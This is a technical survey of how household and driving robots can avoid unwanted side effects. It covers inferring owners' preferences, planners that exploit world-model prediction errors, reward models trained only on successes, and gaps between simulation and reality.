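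Driving rules also cover few kinds of object, mainly vehicles, pedestrians, cyclists and road markings. In a home, the right priority may depend on the individual object and its condition. For example, moving a toaster towards a curtain is harmless only if the toaster is cold. Ranking groups of objects, as Chang and colleagues rank groups of rules, would shorten the list, but someone would still have to assign each object to a group.

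Driving simulators record positions, speeds and a map, which are enough to score most traffic rules. But to score a rule like "break nothing", a robot must predict whether a glass will survive a push. If it predicts wrongly, its scores will be wrong even if its ranking of the rules is perfect.

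## Learning from people which effects they mind

Whether moving a cup matters depends on its owner. One owner wouldn't notice if a robot slid it 20 cm along the counter, but another may have put it there to catch a leak. A designer who sets a weight, a budget or a ranking of rules in advance doesn't know what each owner minds, so the robot has to infer this from whatever evidence people have left, which is always incomplete.

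### A stated reward as a clue

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) starts from the reward that a designer writes. In its example, an engineer called Alice rewards a robot for reaching a target quickly and staying off the grass, and she tests it on maps of grass and dirt. Later the robot meets lava, which Alice never thought of, and if it takes her reward literally, it drives into it.

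They propose that the robot treat the written reward as evidence about the intended one, and interpret it in the light of the places where Alice tested it. They model her as follows:

$$P(\tilde w \mid w^*, \tilde M) \propto \exp\big(\beta\, \mathbb{E}[\,w^{*\top}\phi(\xi) \mid \xi \sim \pi(\xi \mid \tilde w, \tilde M)\,]\big)$$

Here $\tilde w$ is the set of weights Alice wrote, $w^*$ is the set she intends, and $\tilde M$ is the test environment. The features $\phi(\xi)$ describe a trajectory $\xi$, for example by counting its steps on grass, and $\beta$ measures how good Alice is at writing rewards. She is likely to write a reward if it produces behaviour she likes in her tests. Bayes' rule then gives the probability of each possible $w^*$. Since the test maps had no lava, a robot with a huge lava penalty and a robot with none would have behaved identically on them, so Alice's reward provides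 no evidence about lava.

The robot samples several plausible sets of weights and picks the trajectory with the highest worst-case reward across them. On small grid maps with 5% lava, it entered the lava far less often than a robot that followed the written reward.

Suppose the kitchen robot's designer rewarded only speed and tested the robot in kitchens that had chairs but no toaster or glass. The robot considers penalties of up to 100 seconds per metre for moving a toaster and up to 600 seconds for breaking a glass. The worst-case totals, in seconds, are 32 for plan A, 20 for plan B and 75 for plan C, so it chooses plan B. If the test kitchens had contained a toaster, and the designer had kept the reward after watching the robot push it aside, the robot would infer that moving a toaster doesn't matter and choose plan A.

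Planning for the worst case also needs a reference point, so the baseline problem arises here too. If every candidate reward gives the starting state a value of zero, an uncertain robot tends to stay where it is. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues got better results by assigning zero to the average features of the test environment, but they expect the right choice to vary.

The method avoids everything unfamiliar, including good things such as a giant pot of gold, an example from Hadfield-Menell and colleagues. They expect that the robot will have to ask follow-up questions, and *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) pursued this idea. Designers can also give the robot more evidence at the start. In *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018), designers write a separate reward for each of several environments, and the robot infers one reward that explains them all.

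### An intact vase as evidence

People also reveal what they mind by how they keep their rooms. If people who didn't care about a vase knocked it over on 5% of walks past it, the vase would have only a 0.6% chance of surviving 100 walks. An intact vase in a busy corridor is therefore strong evidence that people have been avoiding it.

Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019), in *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World*, turned this into an algorithm. It considers every past $\tau$ that could have ended in the room's current state $s_0$, and looks for the reward weights $\theta$ that make such pasts most likely:

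$$\theta^\star = \arg\max_\theta\ \ln \sum_{\tau \text{ ending in } s_0} p(\tau \mid \theta)$$

The robot then adds the inferred reward to its task reward. Shah and colleagues used gridworlds to compare this method with relative reachability and with a penalty for any deviation from the starting state.

| Test | Deviation penalty | Relative reachability | Inference from the room |
|---|---|---|---|
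| Vase in the way | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| Moving toy train in the way | Fails | Passes | Passes |
| Apples to harvest, no stated reward | Fails | Fails | Passes |
| Train that needs batteries, not mentioned in the reward | Fails | Fails | Passes |
| Vase the person never had to walk around | Passes | Passes | Fails |

With the deviation penalty, the robot broke the toy train to stop it from moving. In the battery test, both penalties discouraged the robot from using up a battery, even though the person wanted the train to run. Only the inferred reward distinguished welcome side effects from unwelcome ones.

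In the last row, the robot broke the distant vase. The person's route had never gone near it, so its survival was no evidence that the person cared about it. When the robot didn't know where the person had started, it avoided the vase, because some of the possible routes led past it. The same limitation applies to an heirloom at the back of a cupboard, which may survive without anyone taking care to avoid it. The robot may also mistake neglect for preference, for example by inferring that a dirty mug left by the sink for a week belongs there.

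Shah and colleagues assumed that the robot knows exactly how the world works and which features matter. *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past* (Lindner, Shah and colleagues, 2021) replaced both assumptions with learned models that run backwards in time. Its algorithm could reproduce a specific skill in a physics simulator from a single state. A kitchen's history involves many more objects than that simulation, and usually several people.

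### Choosing where and how to ask

When the room gives no answer, the robot can ask. Anand and Saisubramanian (2024), in *Adaptive Querying for Reward Learning from Human Feedback*, developed a method for spending a limited budget of questions:

1. The robot groups states by features such as whether there is a vase and whether the floor is carpeted.
2. It samples states from every group, and takes more from groups where the last answers differed most from its predictions.
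3. It chooses one of seven formats. The person can approve or disapprove of actions, correct the robot as it moves, pick the safer of two actions or demonstrate a safe one. Approvals and corrections also come in versions where the person rates the severity. In the seventh format, the robot tracks the person's gaze.
4. It labels each action as having no side effect, a mild one or a severe one, and trains a classifier to extend the labels to states it hasn't asked about.
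5. It converts the labels into penalties of 0, 5 and 10, subtracts them from the task reward, and repeats the process until the budget runs out.

In step 3, the robot picks the format $f$ with the highest value of

$$\frac{\psi(f)}{V_f\, C(f)} + \sqrt{\frac{\log t}{n_f + \epsilon}}$$

where $\psi(f)$ is the chance that the person will answer in that format and $C(f)$ is the effort it takes. $V_f$ is the gap that remains between the answers and the robot's model after it has learned from them. The second term favours formats with few answers so far ($n_f$) as the number of rounds $t$ grows, and $\epsilon$ prevents division by zero.

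In four simulated settings, this method's side-effect penalties were similar to or lower than those of other ways of choosing questions. Anand and Saisubramanian plot the penalty against the budget but don't report how many questions the method saves. The method also made the robot somewhat too cautious. In the vase setting, the average cost of reaching the goal was 63, compared with 36 for a robot that ignored side effects and 54 for one that knew the true penalties. A program simulated the answers in three of the settings, and in the fourth, an Atari game, they came from existing recordings of people's play and eye movements. The method assumes that people reply immediately and accurately.

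Some of the labels are crude, because the robot records a severe side effect whenever a person disapproves without rating the severity. Suppose the owner says no to moving the toaster, and a planner applies these penalties to predicted outcomes. Plan A then totals 12 + 10 = 22 and plan B stays at 20, but plan C, with its 10% chance of a broken glass, totals only 15 + 1 = 16. The planner would choose plan C and risk breaking the glass because the owner mildly objected to moving the toaster.

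### Asking what may change

Anand and Saisubramanian's robot begins by assuming that all its actions are acceptable. The agent in Zhang, Durfee and Singh's *Querying to Find a Safe Policy under Uncertain Safety Constraints in Markov Decision Processes* (2020) instead treats a side effect as forbidden unless it knows the user allows it. It tries to find a permitted plan while asking the user as few questions as possible.

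In the kitchen, the robot would need permission to move the toaster, move the chair or risk the glass. Suppose it estimates a 60% chance of a yes for the toaster and a 90% chance for the chair. Asking about the chair first would take an average of 1.1 questions to get a permitted plan or a no to both. Asking about the toaster first would take 1.4, but the robot would be more likely to end up with the faster plan.

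A world model can keep the list of questions short, because the robot only has to ask about objects that its better rollouts disturb. With 30 objects there are over a billion combinations of permissions, but if those rollouts disturb only three objects, the robot only has to ask about three. However, it won't ask about an accident that the rollouts fail to predict.

### Reward models that have seen only success

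Answering questions in every home takes effort, so developers would like a general way to judge robot behaviour. An embodied reward model takes a video and an instruction and scores how well the robot is doing in each frame. Developers already use these models to train policies, and a planner could use one to score predicted videos.

Tian, Wu and Bajcsy (2026), in *Position: Good Embodied Reward Models Need Bad Behavior Data*, tested three such models on videos of real robots, which human evaluators had also scored. The models agreed with people about which of two attempts was better in 72–77% of pairs when the task was picking and placing objects. Agreement fell to 52–62% for tool use, such as wiping a whiteboard. Guessing would give 50%.

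The models gave higher scores for progress on a task even when it was being done badly. In one video, a robot had to lift a lid and put it on the table without touching a bowl. The lid hit the bowl, but all three models kept raising their scores. In another, nuts spilled outside a plate while two of the models kept raising their scores.

Their training explains much of this. One of the models, ReWind, learns from successful demonstrations to score frame $t$ of a $T$-frame video as $t/T$. Its examples of failure are altered copies of successes, which don't show what happens when a robot drops something. A video that looks close to the end of the task therefore scores well, even with a broken object in the background.

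Tian and colleagues then gave one model examples of failure in its prompt, without retraining it. Written descriptions of the failures barely helped. Adding videos of them raised accuracy by about 8% on simple tasks, and adding frame-by-frame scores for the bad attempts raised it by about 10% even on pouring and tool use. The examples came from the same tasks as the test, so the result is weak evidence of how the model would do with unfamiliar objects.

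One objection is that cameras miss the forces and sounds that reveal damage. Tian and colleagues reply that people could judge the attempts without measuring forces, so the missing sensors can't explain all the errors. That is a good answer for spilled nuts but not for an overheated pan, because a person can't see the overheating any more than a model can. Another objection is that a reward model could output its uncertainty, but without examples of failure, nobody can measure how often it scores a failure as acceptable. Tian and colleagues mainly want developers to stop discarding the failures that robots already produce in routine testing.

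### Written rules

An owner or manufacturer can also write down what a robot must not do. In *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety*, Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues (2025) had AI models draft such rules as a constitution, a list that a language model checks before the robot acts. The models proposed rules based on real scenes, merged them into lists of various lengths, and amended them to add exceptions. One rule concerned other people's property.

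Sermanet and colleagues also built the ASIMOV benchmark, which contains 500,000 situations and 3 million instructions, drawn partly from hospital injury reports. With the best constitution, a model's judgements matched people's 87.7% of the time in normal use and 80.9% in an adversarial version of the test, an average of 84.3%. With no constitution, the normal figure was already 83.6%, so the rules removed about a quarter of the errors in normal use. The effect of a rule also depends on how the model applies its words, and one of the errors they describe depended on whether a banana is "fragile".

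*Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues, 2025) introduced a follow-up, ASIMOV-2.0, which tests whether models can apply such knowledge to what they see. The leading models of September 2025 identified the most likely injury in a written scenario 92.3% of the time on average. They were worse at judging how an action would change the risk, with a top score of 74%. Claude Opus 4.1 was 27 percentage points less accurate at recognising risks in video than in text, and GPT-5 was 40 points less accurate.

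A third test gave each model a rule about the robot's limits, such as a maximum load of 10 kg per arm, and asked it to point to objects the robot could handle. Models broke the rule in 38.6% to 75% of cases. After training on just 200 examples of listing every object and checking each against the rule, a robotics model broke the rule less often than every other model tested.

*Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026) reports that Google's July 2026 model outperformed its predecessor and other frontier models at following safety instructions and noticing nearby people. The model can also detect spills and slips in live video. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) introduced another benchmark, ASIMOV-Agentic, which tests whether a model refuses to pass unsafe commands to a VLA policy and asks a person when it is uncertain. Google DeepMind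 (2026) still tells users, in the model card *Gemini Robotics ER 2*, not to rely on the model where a malfunction could foreseeably damage property.

These benchmarks are about danger, on which people mostly agree, and Jindal and colleagues also removed scenarios on which their five raters disagreed too much. That makes sense for a test with right answers, but it excludes cases like the toaster, where the answer depends on the owner. *ARC* (2026) similarly criticises ASIMOV-Agentic for not addressing what a specific robot is authorised to do at a specific site. An owner could add such permissions to a constitution, but would also have to give them a priority, as in a rulebook.

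### Effort, disagreement and silence

| Method | What people must do | Unfamiliar object | Default without evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inverse reward design | Write a reward and record the test scenes | Avoids it, even if it is harmless | Plans for the worst case |
| Inference from the room | Nothing | Protects it if people had chances to damage it | Little or no penalty |
| Adaptive querying | Answer questions across many situations | Extends labels from similar states | Acceptable |
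| Asking permission | Answer for each object in the way | Asks first | Forbidden |
| Reward model | Rate many videos in advance | May mistake damage for progress | Tends to reward apparent progress |
| Constitution | Check and edit the rules | Relies on the model's general knowledge | The model's own judgement |

All these methods were designed for a single set of preferences, but few homes have just one. Suppose one person moves the toaster to the left every morning and another moves it back every evening. A robot that infers preferences from the room would reach different conclusions at noon and at midnight. Shah and colleagues suggest modelling a room as the work of several people who have different goals but all want to avoid breaking things. This would protect a vase but wouldn't settle where the toaster goes. Sermanet and colleagues chose labels by vote, while acknowledging that people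 differ on what is desirable, but a vote in a household of two can end in a tie. Requiring everyone's consent is safer but restrictive. If each of four people independently had an 80% chance of allowing a given change, all four would allow it only 41% of the time.

A lack of feedback is harder to interpret than disagreement. Suppose a robot that knows nothing about 30 objects asks about ten of them and can't generalise from the answers. It will leave the other 20 unprotected if it starts by assuming that everything is acceptable, and it won't be able to move any of them if it starts by assuming that everything is forbidden.

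It helps to make objecting easier. In *Real-Time Service Robot Replanning via Simple Button Interaction for Improved Task Success* (2026), 133 people, including children, used a service robot with a single button for signalling a mistake. The robot completed 43 of 50 tasks, eight of them only because someone pressed the button and the robot reconsidered. But a button can prevent a side effect, such as a glass falling to the floor, only if someone is watching and presses it in time.

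An owner's silence is stronger evidence that they don't mind a change if they had a chance to object. Suppose there is an even chance that the owner minds a moved toaster, and that an owner who minds and sees it happen objects 70% of the time. If the owner watched and stayed silent, the chance that they mind falls to 23%. If they see only one movement in ten, silence lowers it only to 48%. A robot should therefore keep track of who was in the room when it moved something. It could also treat silence as permission only for changes it can undo, such as moving a toaster, where a wrong guess can be corrected in a few seconds, and ask before doing anything that might break a glass.

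## Planners that exploit errors in the world model

A robot with an exact specification of the side effects its owner objects to can still break a glass, because its planner applies the specification to predicted outcomes, and some predictions are wrong. A plan can score well because it is good or because the world model failed to predict an accident, and the planner picks the highest-scoring plan in either case. Model exploitation means choosing a plan that scores well only because the model predicts its outcome wrongly. The term doesn't imply intent, since an ordinary search for high scores is enough to cause it.

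### How a search finds the errors

Suppose the robot can reach a mug by many slightly different paths past a glass, each with a true 10% chance of breaking the glass. The world model is right on average, but its prediction for any one path has a random error with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points. A more careful path has a 4% chance, which the model predicts exactly because its training data contained many similar movements. The planner picks the path with the lowest predicted risk.

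| Risky paths considered | Their lowest predicted risk, on average | Chance that the planner picks a risky path |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.0% | 0.1% |
| 10 | 6.9% | 1.3% |
| 100 | 5.0% | 13% |
| 1,000 | 3.5% | 74% |

All the risky paths have the same true risk, so the one that looks best is the one whose risk the model underestimates most. With 1,000 of them, the planner usually chooses that path over the careful one, and the average true risk of its choice rises from 4.0% to 8.4%. A more thorough search makes the robot more dangerous, even though "minimise the chance of breaking the glass" is a correct specification and the model has no overall bias.

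Decision theorists call this the optimizer's curse. Qu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *SAFER*, a study of simulated driving, show what limits the damage. Let $J(a)$ be the predicted score of plan $a$, $J^\star(a)$ its true score, and $e(a) = J(a) - J^\star(a)$ the error. If the planner picks $\hat a$ and the best plan is $a^\star$, then

$$J^\star(a^\star) - J^\star(\hat a) \le e(\hat a) - e(a^\star)$$

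The left side is the regret, which is how much worse the chosen plan is than the best one. The inequality holds because the chosen plan's predicted score is at least as high as the best plan's, so any shortfall in its true score must come from the model's errors. Only the errors on these two plans matter, so a model that is accurate on almost every plan can still lead to a bad choice.

*Search or Scoring?* (Jia, Liu and colleagues, 2026) estimates how much better the chosen plan looks than it is. If $N$ plans are equally good and the errors in their scores are independent with standard deviation $\sigma$, the gap is about $\sigma\sqrt{2\ln N}$. Going from 100 plans to 10,000 increases the gap by only about 40%, whereas halving the errors halves it. Similar plans often have similar errors, and an error that all plans share doesn't affect which one is chosen, so the formula probably overstates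 the gap for nearly identical paths.

### Why side effects are exposed

World models tend to make errors that hide side effects. Robot recordings are mostly successful demonstrations, in which the gripper rarely hits anything by accident. Contact also takes up a small part of each image, so a model trained to reproduce whole images is penalized little for getting contact wrong.

In *Beyond the Happy Path*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested five pretrained models on simulated grasps, many of which pushed, tilted or dropped the object. They compared each model with a baseline that copies the first image, and so predicts that nothing moves. The best model's error in the objects' positions was only 10.4% lower than the baseline's, and two models did worse than the baseline. The models predicted the robot's motion more accurately than the objects' motion. For example, one version of Cosmos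 3 had 38% less error than the baseline for the gripper but only 3% less for the objects.

A displacement penalty is almost useless if the world model wrongly predicts that a toaster will stay in place when hit. Plans that hit the toaster then incur almost no penalty, so the planner picks the fastest plan whether or not it hits the toaster.

Video models that stop representing objects once they are out of view may also leave accidents out of their predictions, but none of the planning studies in this section tests whether planners favour rollouts with these omissions.

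### Grasps that work only in the model

In *Reinforced Planning with Latent World Models*, Sommer and Schilling (2026) found that their planner, RP1, exploited the world model's errors about contact. RP1 is a neural network that revises a plan over several rounds. In each round, it receives the current plan, the plan's predicted score, and the direction in which small changes would improve that score, and it outputs a better plan. Sommer and Schilling trained RP1 on imagined rollouts while keeping the world model fixed. RP1 needs nine rollouts per decision, compared with 9,000 for the cross-entropy method.

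In one test, a simulated arm had to move a cube to a goal position. RP1 succeeded in 92.7% of episodes with a world model called LeWorldModel. In some failures, the gripper missed the cube, but the world model had predicted that the cube would attach to the arm anyway. RP1 had presumably learned during training which plans this model overrates, so using few rollouts at run time doesn't prevent exploitation.

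Sommer and Schilling then ran RP1 in the simulator, retrained the world model on the resulting episodes, including the failures, and retrained the planner on the corrected model. Success rose to 95.0%. With a second world model, PLDM, two rounds of retraining raised success from 85.3% to 93.3%. An arm that did nothing would have succeeded in 56% of episodes, so these figures understate the gains. RP1's share of the possible improvement over doing nothing rose from 83% to 89% with LeWorldModel and from 67% to 85% with PLDM. False grasps became much rarer with LeWorldModel, but Sommer and Schilling acknowledge that retraining doesn't eliminate exploitation, and they can't yet characterise when it recurs.

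The experiments measured only whether the cube reached its goal. In a kitchen, the same kind of error could push a mug off the counter, but this would lower the success rate no more than a missed grasp would.

### Convincing videos and bad decisions

A convincing rollout from a video model is weak evidence of a good decision. In *Plausible Videos Can Lead to Poor Decisions*, Kim, Santacatterina and colleagues (2026) measured regret on a scale where 0 is the best available action and 1 is the average result of acting at random. Their tasks included pushing blocks on a table and kicking a ball in a gusty wind. They also varied the training data so that the recorded behaviour departed from a default action in 25%, 5% or 0.5% of clips.

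They trace bad decisions to two causes, which are errors in the model and a lack of recordings of the relevant actions. Their test combines the two. For each alternative action $b$, it calculates

$$\text{Cert}_b = \hat u_\pi - \hat u_b - \hat\varepsilon\,\lVert\hat\alpha_b - \hat\alpha_\pi\rVert$$

where $\hat u_\pi$ and $\hat u_b$ are the predicted results of the planner's choice and of the alternative, and $\hat\varepsilon$ is the model's estimated error. The last factor is large when the training data rarely contain one of the two actions. A decision passes if the result is no lower than a small negative tolerance for every alternative that the data cover. For example, a predicted advantage of 0.2 with an error of 0.05 passes if the last factor is 2, but fails if it is 10.

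In simulated block pushing, the 22% of decisions that passed had an average regret of 0.06, and the rest averaged 0.38. When Kim and colleagues instead selected the 22% with the best image quality, those had a regret of 0.49 and the rest 0.26, so the better-looking videos led to worse decisions.

The remedy, CURE, selects a fix based on the test result. If the data lack the relevant actions, someone records them. If the actions are present but rare, training gives them more weight. If several well-covered actions score about the same, the planner runs more rollouts. Averaged over four tasks, CURE reduced regret from 0.69 to 0.39 when only 0.5% of clips departed from the default action. Most of this improvement came from 300 new recordings. The reductions were smaller when more clips departed from the default, from 0.26 to 0.18 at 5% and from 0.13 to 0.11 at 25%.

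Household accidents are comparable to the rarest actions in these tests. Kim and colleagues scored only task progress. A designer could add breakage to the score, but the test would still rely on an error estimated from held-out recordings. If nothing breaks in those recordings either, the estimate won't reflect the model's errors about breakage.

### Bad predictions, bad scores and short rollouts

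A plan can also fail because the score is wrong or the rollout is too short. Designers need to identify the cause, because a better world model fixes only bad predictions.

Jia and colleagues developed a way to check why a planner failed. They took tasks with a known solution and scored that solution with the planner's cost, which is the distance between the predicted outcome and the goal image. If the solution scored better than everything the planner had tried, the search had missed it. Otherwise, the cost had ranked a bad plan at least as high as the solution. To find out why, they applied the same cost to the actual outcome in the simulator.

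In a flat block-pushing task, most failures came from the search for plans. On the manipulation benchmark Metaworld, all 67 failures of one world model came from ranking plans by inaccurate predictions. When applied to real outcomes, the cost function separated successes from failures almost perfectly, scoring 0.94 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. When applied to predicted outcomes, it scored 0.54. In failed tasks, the plans that looked best always turned out worse than predicted, typically by a factor of 2.3. Quadrupling the amount of search improved the predicted cost on 108 of 112 tasks, but the number of tasks completed fell from 45 to 43.

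A designer could run the same check on a side-effect penalty by applying it to recordings of real accidents. A displacement penalty would fail this check even with perfect predictions, because it does not measure breakage.

Short rollouts cause a different failure, which persists even when an exact simulator makes the predictions. Alrasheed and colleagues found that with five-step rollouts, making the predictor 81 times larger didn't extend the range over which the planner ranked actions reliably. Rollouts long enough to reach the target extended that range from ten steps to at least twenty.

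Delayed damage is the equivalent problem for side effects. Suppose the robot leaves a glass overhanging the edge of the counter, then shakes it off ten seconds later by closing a drawer. A rollout that ends when the robot lets go of the glass shows only a small displacement. The designer can't extend the rollout to the accident, as Alrasheed and colleagues extended theirs to the target, because nobody knows when an accident will happen.

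One solution is to add an estimate of what happens after the rollout ends. Qu and colleagues predict only 1.6 seconds ahead, then add a learned value for the final state, because the consequences of entering a junction often come later. A kitchen robot would need a similar estimate that gives an overhanging glass a low value, and would have to learn this from examples of glasses that fell.

Even accurate predictions don't help an agent that ignores or misreads them. In *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight*, Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2026) let vision-language models try out actions in an exact copy of their environment. Most of the models, which dated from 2025 or earlier, did worse on average with the copy than without it. The GPT-5 family was the exception.

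### Training on failures

Of the studies in this section, only the one by Qu and colleagues measured damage, by counting collisions. Zhao and colleagues measured how accurately models predict the movement of objects, and the other studies measured task success or regret. The evidence that these remedies prevent side effects is therefore mostly indirect.

Qu and colleagues trained their world model on failures they deliberately caused in a simulator, using partly trained drivers, random noise in the controls and scripted mistakes such as braking too late. These produced about 28,900 collisions. An expert driving policy labelled every recorded moment with the action it would have taken. The planner then drove 76 simulated routes three times.

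| Controller | Collisions with vehicles per 100 km | Collisions with pedestrians per 100 km | Routes completed without a collision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitates the expert, no planning | 27.9 | 19.5 | 38.6% |
| Plans with the world model | 31.7 | 20.6 | 38.2% |
| Also penalises predicted collision risk | 28.3 | 12.7 | 50.4% |
| Also retrains on its own driving | 20.6 | 8.8 | 57.5% |
| Also learns from more failures near pedestrians | 16.0 | 5.5 | 61.8% |

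With planning alone, the car was no safer and also ran 5.7 red lights per 100 km, compared with 1.3 with imitation, although the planner's reward penalised running them. The planner may have been exploiting errors in the world model, which would explain the increase, but the experiment doesn't isolate the cause.

Retraining worked best when it included the parts of the model that score a plan. When Qu and colleagues updated only the prediction of future states, collisions with vehicles fell to 22.7 per 100 km, but collisions with pedestrians didn't fall. Retraining on the planner's own driving also didn't improve the overall driving score in two towns that had supplied no training data. The extra failures near pedestrians made the car more cautious, and it got stuck in 11.0% of episodes instead of 6.6%.

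Failure data can also mislead a model. Drivers brake hard when they are in danger, so a model may learn that braking raises the risk of a collision. To prevent this, Qu and colleagues penalised the model in training whenever it predicted more risk for a harder-braking version of the same manoeuvre. A kitchen model could make a similar mistake if robots in its recordings usually slowed down just before they touched a glass.

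Zhao and colleagues generated failures for robot arms by shifting, rotating or mistiming successful grasps in simulation. Training on these recordings, with extra weight on the areas around contact, reduced one Cosmos 3 model's error in predicting object movement by 28%. The improvement was smaller on clips involving failures (21%) than on other clips (37%). The remaining error was about 70% of the error from predicting that nothing moves. With another model, DreamDojo, this prediction error rose by 21%.

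More encouragingly, the Cosmos 3 model's error in predicting how the outcomes of two actions differ fell by 43%. A planner relies on this difference when it compares a plan with doing nothing. However, Zhao and colleagues didn't test whether a planner using the improved model caused fewer side effects.

### Staying near known actions

A planner can also avoid actions for which its world model had little training data. In *Back on Track*, Crosby, Wang and colleagues (2026) let a trained policy control the robot and used a planner only when progress stalled. The planner starts from the policy's proposed action and varies it mainly in ways that are common in the recordings. The success rate rose from 72.6% to 81.5% in simulation and from 40% to 60% on a real arm. These gains come from the whole system, so they don't show how much the restricted search contributed. Crosby and colleagues write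 that restricting the search reduces exploitation of model errors but doesn't eliminate it.

*WorldPlanner* (2025) restricts the search in a similar way. Khorrambakht, Ortiz-Haro and colleagues record a few hours of a robot handling objects without a set task and train a generator to propose similar movements. Their planner then builds longer plans from these proposals.

Jia and colleagues went further and tested a robot that acted without using the world model to choose among demonstrations. For each of 168 Metaworld tasks, they retrieved the 30 most similar stretches of demonstration. When the robot used the world model to choose among them, it completed at most 87 tasks. When it carried out their average instead, it completed 127. But the retrieval relied on knowing where the robot's hand should end up, and without this information the robot completed only 13 tasks by averaging. Averaging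 also did much worse than planning in the block-pushing task, where the world model's predictions were good.

Keeping a planner's movements close to demonstrated ones probably prevents some side effects, because demonstrators seldom knock things over. But a movement that was harmless in every demonstration may cause damage in different surroundings, for example if the robot reaches through the spot where its owner keeps a vase.

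### Penalties for uncertainty, and replanning

Planners can lower the score of a plan when its predictions vary a lot. The measured benefit is small, although this should counter the selection effect directly. Kim and colleagues compared several such penalties with their standard planner, which already favours actions that are common in its data. When 5% of clips departed from the default action, the standard planner's regret was 0.26. Regret rose to 0.28 both when subtracting a multiple of the spread between rollouts and when judging each action by its worst rollout. It fell to 0.24 with a penalty based on ten separate world models, but this required training and running all ten.

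Penalties on uncertain predictions fail when the model is confidently wrong. If every rollout shows the glass standing still after the arm hits it, the rollouts agree and there is nothing to penalise. Safety filters that treat unfamiliar predictions as failures have the same limitation. In simulated block pushing, uncertainty was also a poor guide to which data to collect. When data was scarcest, adding 300 clips of the actions the model was most uncertain about left a regret of 0.38, the same as adding 300 clips of the usual behaviour. Recording the actions missing from the data reduced regret to 0.29.

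Frequent replanning limits how long the robot acts on a wrong prediction. Alrasheed and colleagues compared planners that saw only the first camera image with planners that received a new one after every step. The new images raised success from 23% to 30% with five-step rollouts and from 36% to 52% with thirty-step rollouts, so replanning complements long rollouts but doesn't replace them.

Replanning helps with side effects only while the robot can still prevent the damage. If a mug starts to slip, the next image may show it in time for the robot to tighten its grip. But if the robot has knocked a glass off the counter, the next image shows the glass already falling, too late for a new plan to save it.

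## Whether predicted side effects match those of real robots

Most experiments on side effects check a robot's predictions against a simulator, which only approximates the real world. SafeDojo's trials on real arms are one of the exceptions, but they covered only collisions with a single box. Larger comparisons between predictions and real robots have mostly measured how often the robot completes its task, which a simulator can predict correctly while getting the side effects wrong.

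### Where simulation and hardware differ

Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *The Reality Gap in Robotics*, distinguish two gaps. The reality gap is the difference between the simulated world and the real one, for example in friction. The performance gap is the difference in how well the same policy $\pi$ does in each:

$$G_{\text{perf}} = \lvert J_{\text{sim}}(\pi) - J_{\text{real}}(\pi) \rvert$$

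where $J$ is the expected total reward. The performance gap can be small even if the reality gap is large. A robot with a firm grip will deliver a mug whether it weighs 300 or 400 grams, and a glass that it topples on the way doesn't change $J$ unless the reward counts toppled glasses.

Friction alone can decide what happens to the glass. Suppose a gripper slowly pushes a glass 7 cm wide at a height of 9 cm. To move the glass, the push must overcome friction at the base, which is $\mu$ times the glass's weight. A force that large tips the glass instead of sliding it if

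$$\mu \times 9\ \text{cm} > 3.5\ \text{cm}$$

or $\mu > 0.39$. With a friction coefficient of 0.3 the glass slides, and with 0.5 it falls over. Aljalbout and colleagues note that such values are hard to measure and can change over time. Simulators also simplify contact to save computation, for instance by treating it as a force at a single point, and most of them assume that objects are perfectly rigid.

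Other differences come from the robot. *Closing the Reality Gap* (2026), a study of a robot hand, points out that a simulator supplies exact positions, while a real robot must estimate them from noisy camera images. Real joints also have some play and respond late. An arm moving at half a metre per second travels 2.5 cm during a 50-millisecond delay, which may be enough to hit a glass it should have stopped short of.

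Robots can perform much worse in reality than in simulation when a task depends on force. *CoRMA* (2026) reports that an earlier method, FORGE, was nearly perfect at meshing gears and inserting pegs in simulation, but on the real robot it succeeded in 25.0% of gear-meshing trials and 12.5% of peg-insertion trials.

Soft materials and liquids are even harder to predict. *Amortizing Object-Trajectory Tracking with a Differentiable Contact World Model* (2026) describes a policy for moving objects along given paths that succeeded in 81.7% of simulated trials and about 72% of real ones. Its contact model doesn't cover soft objects, grains or contact among several objects. A kitchen robot would need a model that covers all three to predict that a toaster will push a bag of flour off the counter. Developers can instead learn from real accidents, as Nakamura and colleagues did with their open bag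 of sweets.

### From random variation to measurement

Developers still use an older remedy, domain randomisation. They draw new values for friction or mass in each training episode instead of finding the correct ones, so the policy has to work across a range that should include the real values. Li, Hsu and colleagues (2024) note in *Evaluating Real-World Robot Manipulation Policies in Simulation* that this worked for walking robots and for robot hands that turn objects in their grip.

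Randomisation can make a policy more careful. If a robot trains with friction coefficients between 0.2 and 0.6 and loses reward for toppled glasses, it may learn to avoid high pushes because they sometimes topple glasses. Randomisation is less useful for predicting what will happen in a particular kitchen. If a planner drew friction evenly from the same range, the glass would fall in about 53% of its rollouts, a figure that reflects the range the developers chose. In the real kitchen, the same push would topple the glass either nearly every time or almost never.

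Engineers now also measure the gap between simulation and reality, and *Physical AI* (2026) recommends identifying its cause before trying to fix it. To check the dynamics, engineers send identical commands to the simulated and the real robot and compare the responses. They can then adjust the simulator's parameters until the responses match (system identification), train a model to correct the remaining error, or randomise whatever they can't determine.

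Li and colleagues used system identification for SIMPLER, a set of simulated copies of real robot set-ups. They replayed recorded commands and tuned the stiffness and damping of the simulated joints to minimise the gripper's position error,

$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T} \lVert x_i - x'_i \rVert$$

plus a similar term for its orientation. Here $x_i$ is the gripper's real position at step $i$ and $x'_i$ its simulated position. Other objects don't appear in the formula, so a simulator can match the arm closely and still misplace everything the arm touches. An engineer concerned with side effects could replay the commands in a cluttered scene and add each object's position error.

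### Gemini policies in a video model

A video model needs no friction coefficient, because it learns from recordings how objects move. In *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator*, Choromanski, Devin and colleagues (2025) tested how well such a model predicts the performance of real robots. They fine-tuned Google's Veo 2 on robot recordings to predict future images from the current images of four cameras and a series of robot poses. A policy then acts on the predicted images as if they came from real cameras.

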